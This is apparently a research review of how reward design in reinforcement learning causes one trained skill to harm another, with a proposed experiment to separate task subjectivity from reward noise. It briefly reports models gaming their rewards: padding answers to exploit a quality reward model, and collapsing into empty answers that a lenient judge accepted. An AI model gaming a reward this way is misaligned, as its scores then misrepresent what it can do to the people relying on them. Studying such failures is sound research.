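The reward can determine whether training harms another skill, even when the prompts stay the same. In the clearest example, training on writing prompts lowered a model's instruction-following score when the reward covered only writing quality, but raised it when the reward also covered the explicit limits in each prompt. Errors in a mathematics reward can also do damage, even though nobody disputes the correct answers. None of the experiments found so far varies both the task and the reward and then measures the harm to a second domain.

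### Writing prompts with and without a check on constraints

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on 8,739 creative-writing prompts under several rewards. One reward was a writing-quality score from a model trained on 200,000 human comparisons between two texts. Another was a pass or fail mark for meeting the explicit limits in a prompt, such as a slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. This objective part of the reward also came from a model, a larger Qwen that drew up a checklist and worked through it.

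Their main method combines the two by subtracting a penalty $\delta$ from the quality score of every answer that breaks a limit. Suppose a group has $n$ answers with quality scores $r_i$, and $k$ of them break a limit. The penalty must satisfy

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the best score among the answers that break a limit and $\gamma$ is a small margin. This puts all of those answers below the group's mean. For example, take three answers with scores of 8, 8 and 3, where the second breaks a limit and $\gamma=1$. The penalty is $(24+3-19)/2=4$, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. GRPO now makes the second answer less likely, whereas without the penalty it would have tied for best.

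The next table compares the rewards on one writing test and two instruction-following tests. IFEval uses about 500 prompts whose instructions a program can check, and ComplexBench combines several instructions in each prompt.

| Reward during training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
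| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| Penalty method without resampling | 7.34 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| Full penalty method | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Rewarding quality alone lowered the IFEval score by about 3 points, or some 15 prompts, and the ComplexBench score by over 6 points. The full penalty method raised the IFEval score to 86.65. That method also discards uninformative groups and draws new prompts, so the fairer comparison is the version without this step, which scored 6.7 points above the quality-only model on IFEval. Both runs used the same writing prompts and the same starting model, so the subjectivity of writing can't explain the difference.

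A bias in the quality score probably explains part of it. The quality-only model's answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which Liao and colleagues interpret as exploitation of the reward model. Longer answers would also break more length limits. Training on the constraint check alone lowered writing quality from 6.14 to 5.73.

Instruction following was barely a second domain in this experiment, though, because the writing prompts contained instructions and the successful reward scored whether the model followed them. The experiment therefore shows that a skill can decline when the reward leaves it out, and that including it prevents the loss. Liao and colleagues did not test mathematics or code, where a writing reward could not score the missing skill in the same way.

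### A more accurate judge for chat

*CARE-RL* changes only the reward for chat, then tests mathematics. Its reward model selects a judging method based on the prompt. For a story, it lists aspects such as coherence and style, comments on each, and then gives one overall score. For a travel plan with a budget and a schedule, it writes a rubric and marks each requirement separately. It sets the criteria before scoring and applies the same ones to every answer to that prompt.

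The researchers built this judge by training Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, on 10,000 prompt-answer pairs. On three judging tests, its verdicts matched the reference 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for judging without a protocol.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, chat and mathematics, in that order. The ablation allows two comparisons between the judges, one with the projection method that protects earlier skills and one without it. The paper describes the first run below only as lacking both components, so it is an inference that this run used the direct judge.

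| Judge for chat | Projection | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Chooses a protocol | No | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Direct | Yes | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Chooses a protocol | Yes | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

The better judge raised chat scores by about 3 points in both comparisons, but mathematics scores fell by 0.3 and 0.6. These drops are no larger than the standard deviation of about 0.6 the paper reports for repeated answers from one model. If inaccurate judging of chat responses were a major cause of lasting damage to mathematics, a judge this much more accurate should have reduced it.

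But mathematics came last, so that stage could have repaired any damage from chat training. In the standard sequence, the mathematics score fell from 52.7 to 48.1 during the chat stage and then rose to 62.3 during the mathematics stage. It would be more useful to compare the scores straight after chat training under each judge, but the paper gives that score for only one run. Instruction following had no later stage to repair it, and its scores were 0.3 and 0.6 points higher with the better judge. These differences are too small to support much.

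There is also a reason to treat the figures in *CARE-RL* with caution. In its results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, one baseline has chat scores of 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9, averaging 38.3. Cai and colleagues report the same four figures, in the same order, for their Qwen model trained on mathematics and then chat, but the second and third figures come from different tests in the two papers. The match is unlikely to be chance, and *CARE-RL* does not explain it.

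### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

Other researchers have compared types of reward for open-ended writing more directly. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for comparing two texts instead of scoring each alone, because a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a reference point. It adds that comparisons reduce the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty and discourage habits such as padding.

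The argument about hard prompts is weaker for GRPO, which already subtracts each prompt's average score. Comparisons can still help if they rank the answers within a group more accurately.

*MatrixReward* (2026) provides some evidence that changing only the reward affects performance. Its method compares answers in pairs on each criterion of a rubric and combines the results into a reward. When the researchers scored each answer separately instead, but combined the results in the same way, the average over four benchmarks fell from 63.02 to 57.86. The rubric alone therefore did not account for the method's gain.

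A judge's accuracy does not reliably predict which reward will train the best model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models. The rubric's content also matters, because a more accurate judge would not correct the wrong criteria. In one experiment the survey cites, rubrics written with reference answers led to a score of 35.9 on a health benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

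These comparisons report how well a model learns the open-ended task, but not how its performance on mathematics or code changes. They therefore do not show whether a pairwise or rubric reward for writing causes less interference than a scalar one.

### WildChat prompts with two kinds of reward

*To Mix or To Merge* used rules to score answers to WildChat prompts, while Cai and colleagues used a reward model. Training on the 16,575 rule-scored prompts alone raised the AIME24 mathematics score from 56.04 to 67.81 and the AIME25 score from 51.30 to 60.52. The AIME24 gain was larger than that from training on code or science. Scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench also rose, by 4.9 and 1.1 points.

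By contrast, the joint model trained by Cai and colleagues ended 2.4 points below their mathematics expert. It is tempting to conclude that the checkable reward turned a harmful set of prompts into a helpful one. But the studies differ in much more than the reward:

| | *To Mix or To Merge* | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base after 14 million worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning |
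| Prompts | WildChat with added instructions | WildChat |
| Amount of training | About 51,200 prompts, 16 answers each | About 15,100 prompts, 8 answers each |
| Baseline for mathematics | Model before reinforcement learning | Mathematics expert |

The difference in baseline alone could produce the contrast. The instruction-following model in *To Mix or To Merge* also falls short of that paper's mathematics expert, scoring 67.81 on AIME24 against 77.66. Cai and colleagues' chat-only model averaged 54.8 in mathematics, 6.5 points below their expert. Compared with mathematics training, both kinds of reward look worse for mathematics, as one would expect of training in any other domain.

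A judged reward can also appear to help when the trained model is compared with the starting model, as it did when Yin and colleagues trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues' results also show no sign that chat training steadily reduces mathematical skill. When they extended chat-only training from two passes to four, the mathematics average rose from 54.8 to 58.7.

The joint runs use the same kind of baseline, but their results still differ. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its mathematics expert on AIME24, while Cai and colleagues' joint model fell behind its own. However, the first run also included code and science, which improved mathematics when used alone. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused the difference, though it is a good reason to test the reward on identical prompts.

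### Mathematics with inaccurate rewards

Another approach is to keep the mathematics problems and make their reward worse. If this reproduces the harm seen with writing, then unreliable scores are enough to cause it. Gupta and Joshi collect several such experiments:

| Reward for mathematics | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 rose from 4.8 to 72.0, against 75.9 with accurate rewards |
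| Flipped for 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Assigned at random | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with accurate rewards |
| Assigned at random | Llama and OLMo 2 models | Little gain, or a loss |

Flipping a reward means marking right answers wrong and wrong answers right. When 40% of questions have flipped rewards, the other 60% still push the model towards correct answers, so it can learn, but more slowly. In the same study, models learned nothing at 50%, where the flipped and correct rewards cancel out.

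The large gain on Qwen2.5-7B probably overstates how well noisy rewards teach mathematics. Li, Pan and colleagues measured a MATH500 score of 56.4 for the untrained base model, so a starting score of 4.8 suggests that the scoring program could not parse most of its answers. Learning the expected format may account for much of the gain.

Errors that follow a pattern tend to do more damage than random ones. In one experiment, researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the references replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced.

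Language models used to judge mathematics reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study they cite, judges at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. With another judge, which returned only yes or no, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

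These failures happened on problems with undisputed answers, so the quality of the reward signal must be responsible. But most of the experiments measured the damage in mathematics itself. Training with a similarly flawed writing judge might mainly make the model's writing worse without affecting its mathematics.

One study does report damage elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Modular Gradient Surgery, trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with a reward that accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, at rates they set separately. They also developed methods to correct the updates using estimates of these error rates, which brought mathematics scores close to those from accurate rewards.

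Uncorrected noise coincided with a large loss outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a bad reward signal on a precise task can harm a second domain. The 30-point loss is also far larger than the mathematics losses in the writing studies.

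The survey does not specify whether 73.9 is the score of the untrained model or of one trained with accurate rewards. Only a comparison with the second would isolate the effect of the noise, because mathematics training can lower a science score even when every reward is right, as Yang and colleagues found. Unreadable answers could also account for part of the drop.

### Why model families respond differently

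A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, yet it helped Qwen2.5-Math a great deal and other models very little. This makes any comparison between studies that used different models harder to interpret.

Memorised test questions may be part of the reason. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model recall memorised answers instead of working them out.

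Prompt format may also explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math's scores depend heavily on the prompt, and that an earlier experiment with random rewards left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. If that omission lowered the starting score, almost any training that restored the habit of boxing answers would have looked like better mathematics. Other researchers attribute the gains to GRPO's limit on probability increases, which may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code. A competing explanation is that this effect is too small to account for the gains, and that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

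Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model using two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open seven-billion-parameter model. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on higher-quality data. They generated a fixed set of answers with each checkpoint, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. They ran each combination 16 times and tested the trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

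| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average after | Best run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 27.2 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the gain must also depend on the model being trained. Memorised questions can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. A reward that harms Qwen's mathematics might not affect Llama's, or the reverse, so a fair test of the reward has to use the same checkpoint throughout.

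The spread between runs is just as important. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one reached 80.0 in its best run but averaged 18.0. Random rewards are an extreme case, and ordinary training should vary less, but most of the interference studies compare single runs, where a difference of two or three points could easily be due to the random seed.

Mao and colleagues also kept the reward random and changed the prompt. They replaced every mathematics question with random tokens, and either kept or removed the surrounding instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% accuracy to 68.5%. Without it, measured accuracy never exceeded 23% in any run. The prompt can therefore change what a model learns even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. If this also holds for stories, writing prompts and mathematics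 prompts could affect the model differently even when their rewards are equally uninformative.

### The missing combination

The experiments that come closest to separating the task from the reward each leave out part of the comparison. The table includes the preliminary trials by Cai and colleagues described earlier, which changed the format rule in the mathematics reward before a chat stage. The stricter rule also led to better chat scores than the looser one.

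| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Effect measured in another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Writing prompts and starting model | Quality score, constraint check or both | Instruction following, which one of the rewards covered |
| *CARE-RL* | Domains, order and starting model | Judge for chat | Mathematics, but only after further mathematics training |
| Cai and colleagues, format trials | Mathematics and chat tasks | Format rule, and in some runs an entropy bonus | Mathematics during later chat training |
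| Cai, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics task | Errors in the reward | School science |
| Mao and colleagues, prompt test | Random reward and starting model | Instruction in the prompt | None |

The first four experiments change the reward for one kind of task, and the last changes the prompt under one kind of reward. None of them gives writing and mathematics equally unreliable rewards and then compares how much training on each harms the same third skill. They also don't measure how much readers disagree about the answers, so subjectivity never varies by a known amount.

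The explanation based on the reward therefore has more experimental support than the one based on subjectivity. Liao and colleagues show that changing the reward is enough to turn a loss in instruction following into a gain, and the ARC-Challenge result suggests that errors in a precise reward can damage an unrelated skill. Subjectivity has no comparable result because no experiment has changed how much readers disagree while keeping the reward equally accurate.

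## What experiment would separate subjectivity from the reward signal?

To separate subjectivity from the reward signal, an experimenter could train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems and a second domain, varying the second domain's task and reward independently. If an inaccurate reward for factual questions reduced mathematics performance as much as an equally inaccurate reward for stories, subjectivity would not be needed to explain the losses. A few runs per condition could detect a large effect, but detecting a small one would take well over a hundred runs in total. Even then, the experiment could not isolate subjectivity completely, because readers' disagreement can affect the model only through the prompts and the scores.

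### What each explanation predicts

All the proposed explanations are compatible with a lower mathematics score after training on writing. They differ in what should happen when the experimenter changes one thing:

| Explanation | Change | Expected effect on the mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Use a task that divides readers more, with an equally accurate reward | Grows |
| Reward noise or bias | Add errors to the reward for the same task | Grows, even if the task is objective |
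| Reward scale | Change the spread of scores or the number of ties, keeping the ranking | Grows or shrinks |
| Output entropy | Hold entropy at its starting level | Shrinks |
| Dissimilar content | Keep the story prompts but score them with a fixed check | Stays the same |
| Dilution | Give every run the same amount of mathematics | Disappears |

More than one explanation can be true. Entropy may also be an intermediate step, since a noisy reward could make the model's outputs more random, which could then lower the mathematics score.

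### Measuring subjectivity

To measure how subjective a task is, the experimenter shows pairs of answers to several competent readers and asks which is better. If a share $q$ of readers prefers the first answer, the chance that two randomly chosen readers agree is

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

A 90–10 split gives 82% agreement and a 60–40 split gives 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

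$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e=0.5$, 70% agreement gives a κ of 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common. If two readers each call a random 95% of stories coherent, they agree 90.5% of the time, but κ is zero. *Frankentext* (2025), which evaluates stories assembled from text fragments, reports raw agreement of 0.67 to 0.97 and warns that unbalanced labels can make chance-corrected agreement low even when raw agreement is high.

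Readers should also judge some pairs twice. If they often reverse their own choices, low agreement may come from haste or indifference. If they repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, they differ in taste.

### Published figures for writing

Published rates of agreement on creative writing range from near zero to over 90%, partly because studies ask different readers different questions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the clearest example. In that study, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers read pairs of excerpts, one by a professional-level writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author.

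How subjective a set of texts is depends on who judges it. The trained readers agreed moderately about writing quality, but the general readers hardly agreed. When the AI excerpts came from models fine-tuned on the author's complete works, agreement (κ) rose from 0.41 to 0.67 among trained readers and only from 0.08 to 0.12 among general readers.

Other studies compare readers with a judging model. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) checked its judge on 100 samples. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used 30 pairs, each rated by one reviewer. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people compare arguments, which are also open to dispute.

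| Study | What was compared | Agreement between readers | Agreement between judge and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers | Writing quality | κ = 0.41 | – |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers | Writing quality | κ = 0.08 | – |
| *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* | Story quality and diversity | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* | Creative quality | – | 40.0%, κ = 0.08 |
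| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* | Following constraints | – | 63.3%, κ = 0.54 |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit stories | – | 73% for the best untrained judge |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Arguments | 56.0%, α = 0.12 | 72.0% with the majority |

The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority of readers more often than two readers matched each other. Differences in taste can explain this. If each reader has a 67% chance of choosing the more popular argument, two readers will agree 56% of the time. A judge that always chose the more popular argument would still disagree with a given reader about a third of the time. Comparing a judge with one reader per pair of arguments therefore mixes the judge's errors with differences in taste.

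Some published figures look better than they would for the whole task because the more subjective material was filtered out. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests, dropped its story-writing questions from human annotation because they were too subjective. For another story test, it kept only measures on which expert agreement had reached a κ of at least 0.4. An experiment on subjectivity needs to include the pairs that such filters remove.

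A reward can be unreliable even where human readers largely agree, so poor agreement between a judge and readers doesn't show that a task is subjective. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labels and tried to reconstruct the instruction behind them. Across about 1,200 concepts, people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those that the models struggled to convey. An experimenter can therefore vary the reliability of the reward separately from the subjectivity of the task.

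### Measuring the reward signal

The experimenter next needs to know how the judge's scores behave. Scoring the same answers repeatedly reveals random error. If two scorings have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ scorings has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variance that does not come from random error. In the earlier example of a noisy judge, only 20% of the variance reflected quality, so $\rho=0.2$. Averaging 16 scorings would raise it to 0.8.

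Repeating a judgment does not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, the judge kept its preference in 83.3% of pairs for creative quality and 76.7% for constraints when the two texts swapped places, yet it agreed with reviewers far less on creative quality. Spangher and colleagues point out that a judge can also pass a consistency test by giving every text the same label or applying the same wrong rule each time.

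A check for bias must compare the scores with something outside the judge, such as the votes of many readers or the length of the answers. In Fein and colleagues' data, 65% of the preferred stories were the longer ones, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this step strongly favoured longer stories. For GRPO, the experimenter should measure the correlation between score and length within each group of answers to the same prompt, because the advantages exclude differences between prompts. The experimenter should also measure the tie rate and the spread of scores within each group.

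These checks matter because the judges used in the interference studies do not do well on the closest published tests. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues built 1,800 pairs of creative texts, removing clear grammatical errors, factual errors and large length differences. Random guessing would pick the preferred text in about 50% of the pairs.

| Interference study | Reward for writing or chat | Closest published test | Agreement with readers |
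|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | gpt-4.1-mini | Reddit stories | 63.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | English pairs from Ying and colleagues | 46.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Skywork-Reward series | English pairs from Ying and colleagues | 53.1% for the 8B model |

The figures probably understate how accurate these rewards were in training. Ying et al. removed the easy cases from their test, while a group of eight training answers may include an obviously broken one. Li et al. and Ding et al. also gave their judges a reference answer. The Qwen version in the test may differ from the one used for training.

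The test's labels also have limits, because Ying and colleagues accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text by a large enough margin, so a 2–1 split could pass. Still, one reward model scored 81.8% on the English pairs, so the labels follow a predictable pattern.

Some of the errors were systematic. On English scripts for plays and films, 13 of the 14 language models acting as judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. Random errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, with some judges above it and some below. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, but the pattern suggests that the judges shared a preference that readers did not.

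### A crossed design

A crossed design would test an objective task and a subjective task, each with a clean reward and a noisy one. The objective task could be factual questions that take several paragraphs to answer and have a known conclusion that a program can check. The subjective task would be short stories of similar length, on prompts that divide readers.

The clean story reward is the hardest part to build. A run with 64 story prompts per step, eight stories per prompt and 500 steps produces 256,000 stories, too many for people to read. Many readers would also be needed when opinion is closely divided. About 11 votes can distinguish an 80–20 split from an even one, but a 55–45 split needs about 385.

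A practical substitute is to train a reward model on many readers' votes, freeze it, and use its score as the experiment's definition of a good story. Fein and colleagues trained reward models that matched 78% of the Reddit votes. On new stories written by language models, people preferred the story the reward model scored highest to the one it scored lowest by 57% to 41%. The target would therefore follow readers' taste only loosely, but the experimenter would know it exactly and could add a known amount of error to it.

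Every reward should be 0 or 1 so that both tasks have the same number of reward levels. A story could earn 1 if it scores above the median of the starting model's stories for the same prompt. For each task, the training program would draw prompts until 64 groups contained both rewards, which prevents ties from giving one task more influence than the other.

The noisy rewards flip each verdict with probability $e$. Given one good answer and one bad, the flipped verdicts rank them correctly with probability $(1-e)^2$, reverse them with probability $e^2$, and otherwise tie. Counting a tie as half correct gives an accuracy of

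$$(1-e)^2+e(1-e)=1-e$$

Flipping 27% of the factual verifier's verdicts at random would make the objective reward as unreliable as a subjective judge that ranks 73% of pairs correctly. A further pair of runs could flip verdicts in favour of longer answers, to test bias separately from random noise.

The full set of runs would be:

| Run | Second task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, clean | Factual questions | Accurate verifier |
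| Objective, noisy | Factual questions | Verifier with 27% of verdicts flipped |
| Subjective, clean | Stories | Fixed target score |
| Subjective, noisy | Stories | Target score with 27% of verdicts flipped |
| Checkable form | Stories | Fixed check on required words and number of paragraphs |
| Placebo | Stories | Judge's verdicts shuffled among the answers to each prompt |
| Mathematics only | None | – |

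The checkable-form run helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of the reward's source. If it harms mathematics as much as the clean story run, merely writing stories may be the problem. The placebo keeps the same number of passes and failures in every group but removes any link with quality. If it does as much harm as the noisy story reward, mathematics can suffer without the model learning anything about good writing. The mathematics-only run is also needed because random rewards can change a model's mathematics score, so the placebo may have its own effects.

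Every run must include the same amount of mathematics. The simplest way to ensure this is to alternate single updates on mathematics and the second task until each run has made 500 mathematics updates on the same 32,000 prompts. The optimiser should keep separate running statistics for the two tasks, because large gradients from stories could otherwise shrink the next mathematics step. Alternating differs slightly from ordinary joint training, so the experimenter should repeat the main comparison with mixed batches.

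The starting checkpoint, drift penalty, token limit and sampling temperature should also be identical. Counting unfinished and unreadable mathematics answers would show whether a lower score reflects weaker reasoning or a change in format.

### An invented example

Suppose the four main combinations gave the following losses in mathematics, in points below the mathematics-only run. These numbers are invented.

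| Task | Clean reward | Noisy reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Subjective | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The average effect of noise is

$$\frac{(3.5-0.5)+(4.0-1.0)}{2}=3.0$$

and the average effect of subjectivity is

$$\frac{(1.0-0.5)+(4.0-3.5)}{2}=0.5$$

The interaction shows whether noise does more harm on the subjective task:

$$(4.0-1.0)-(3.5-0.5)=0$$

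In this example, noise causes a 3-point loss on either task. The 0.5-point loss that remains with an objective task and a clean reward comes from adding any second domain.

Most existing studies compare only two of these combinations: an objective task with a clean reward and a subjective task with a noisy one. Researchers making this comparison would find losses of 0.5 and 4.0, and could easily attribute the whole 3.5-point gap to subjectivity, although the task accounts for only 0.5 points of it.

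If the subjective, noisy run had lost 6.0 points instead, the interaction would be 2.0. Noise would then account for 3 lost points on factual questions and 5 on stories, and neither noise nor subjectivity alone would describe the result.

### Testing entropy and gradient size as intermediate causes

The crossed design would show that noise causes harm, but not how. To test whether noise does so by changing entropy, the experimenter would repeat all four runs while holding entropy near its starting level with an adjustable bonus, as Jin and colleagues did for mathematics. If the effect of noise fell from 3.0 points to 1.0, changes in entropy would be a plausible explanation for the 2.0-point drop. If the effect stayed at 3.0, entropy might still rise in the noisy runs, but that would not explain the lower mathematics scores.

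The bonus must apply in every run, because the bonus itself affects learning. The experimenter should also try the reverse, by raising entropy in the clean runs to the level seen in the noisy ones. If noise lowers mathematics scores by raising entropy, then raising entropy alone should lower them too. Every entropy measurement should use the same set of texts.

Gradient size needs a similar test. At each step, the program would rescale the second task's gradient to a fixed length before updating the model. If noise then did less harm, this would suggest that part of the harm came from noise making those updates too large. If the harm remained, the direction of the updates would be the more likely cause. The rescaling has to come after the optimiser makes any adjustment for recent gradient size, because that adjustment could otherwise undo it.

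Measuring an intermediate variable is easier than controlling it, but gives weaker evidence of causation. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a statistical mediation analysis to ask why trained readers disliked excerpts that software could identify as AI-written. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between detectability and dislike. A similar analysis could estimate how much of the mathematics loss is associated with a change in entropy, but a third factor might drive both. Controlling entropy directly would make that explanation less likely.

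### How many runs and test problems?

Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores because of random choices in training. With $n$ runs of each combination and a standard deviation of $s$ between identical runs, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$ for the effect of noise or subjectivity and $2s/\sqrt n$ for the interaction. The three GRPO runs that Yu and colleagues made with Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which serves as a rough guide:

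| Runs per combination | Total runs | Standard error of each main effect | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 45 | 180 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. Three runs per combination would be enough to detect the 3-point effect of noise in the example. Detecting the half-point effect of subjectivity would take about 45 runs per combination, or 180 in all. With ten runs per combination, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.75 points, so an estimate of 0.5 points would be consistent with no effect but not with a 3-point effect. A realistic study could therefore show that subjectivity matters less than noise, but not that it has no effect.

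The experimenter should test the models on several hundred new problems at a range of difficulties. Suppose the difference between two models' success rates varies across problems with a standard deviation of 25 points. Even if the models attempt each problem many times, the average difference has a standard error of 4.6 points with 30 problems, 1.1 with 500 and 0.8 with 1,000. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same problems.

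One set of stories and one set of factual questions would also be too few to support a general claim. Repeating the experiment with, for example, poems and personal essays instead of stories, and logic puzzles and code instead of factual questions, would show whether the result depends on the chosen tasks.

### Can a subjective task have a clean reward?

The most serious objection to this design is that a clean reward may change what the model learns from the stories. Making the score precise requires deciding whose taste it should follow, and readers want different things. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, models imitated authors from instructions and a few examples. Trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers leaned towards the AI ones.

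Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such differences are meaningful rather than noise. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers over 1,471 stories and found two broad profiles. Readers in the first, mostly lay people, valued readability and rich language. Those in the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to theme, rhetorical variety and how emotion moves through the story.

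Averaging the scores of experts and lay readers can give the highest reward to a story that is neither group's favorite. Suppose experts score three stories 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and lay readers score them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The averages are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60, so a model trained on the average learns to write stories like the third.

A checklist would be more repeatable but would leave out qualities that are hard to list, so *CARE-RL* scores stories as a whole. On this view, an experimenter who makes the reward more repeatable has replaced a subjective task with an objective one, such as predicting a particular panel's verdict.

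The clean and noisy story rewards have the same target, so the only planned difference between the two runs is the added error. The comparison therefore measures the effect of noise, whatever taste the target represents. The experimenter can repeat it with one target trained on experts' votes and another trained on lay readers' votes. If noise lowers the score by about 3 points under both, the result doesn't depend on whose taste the reward follows.

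The estimate for subjectivity is less secure, because stories differ from factual questions in many ways besides how much readers disagree. A better test would compare fiction prompts on which readers mostly agree with fiction prompts that divide them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) set a precedent by studying how agreement in the training data affects reward models for summaries. In one example, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries. The two sets of fiction prompts should match in genre, length and the accuracy of the reward. If subjectivity causes the interference, training on the prompts that divide readers should reduce mathematics performance more.

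In ordinary training, disagreement between readers is one reason judges are noisy. The design deliberately keeps that disagreement from making the reward less accurate, so its 0.5-point effect is only what subjectivity does when the reward is equally accurate. A developer without a clean reward for stories would face the full 4-point loss.

The experimenter also can't assign disagreement to prompts at random. A GRPO update uses the prompts, the model's answers and their scores, but no separate measure of how many readers would object, so disagreement can't change the model on its own once the reward is fixed. If divisive prompts still did more harm, the cause would have to be in the texts themselves, perhaps an ambiguity that both divides readers and changes how the model writes.
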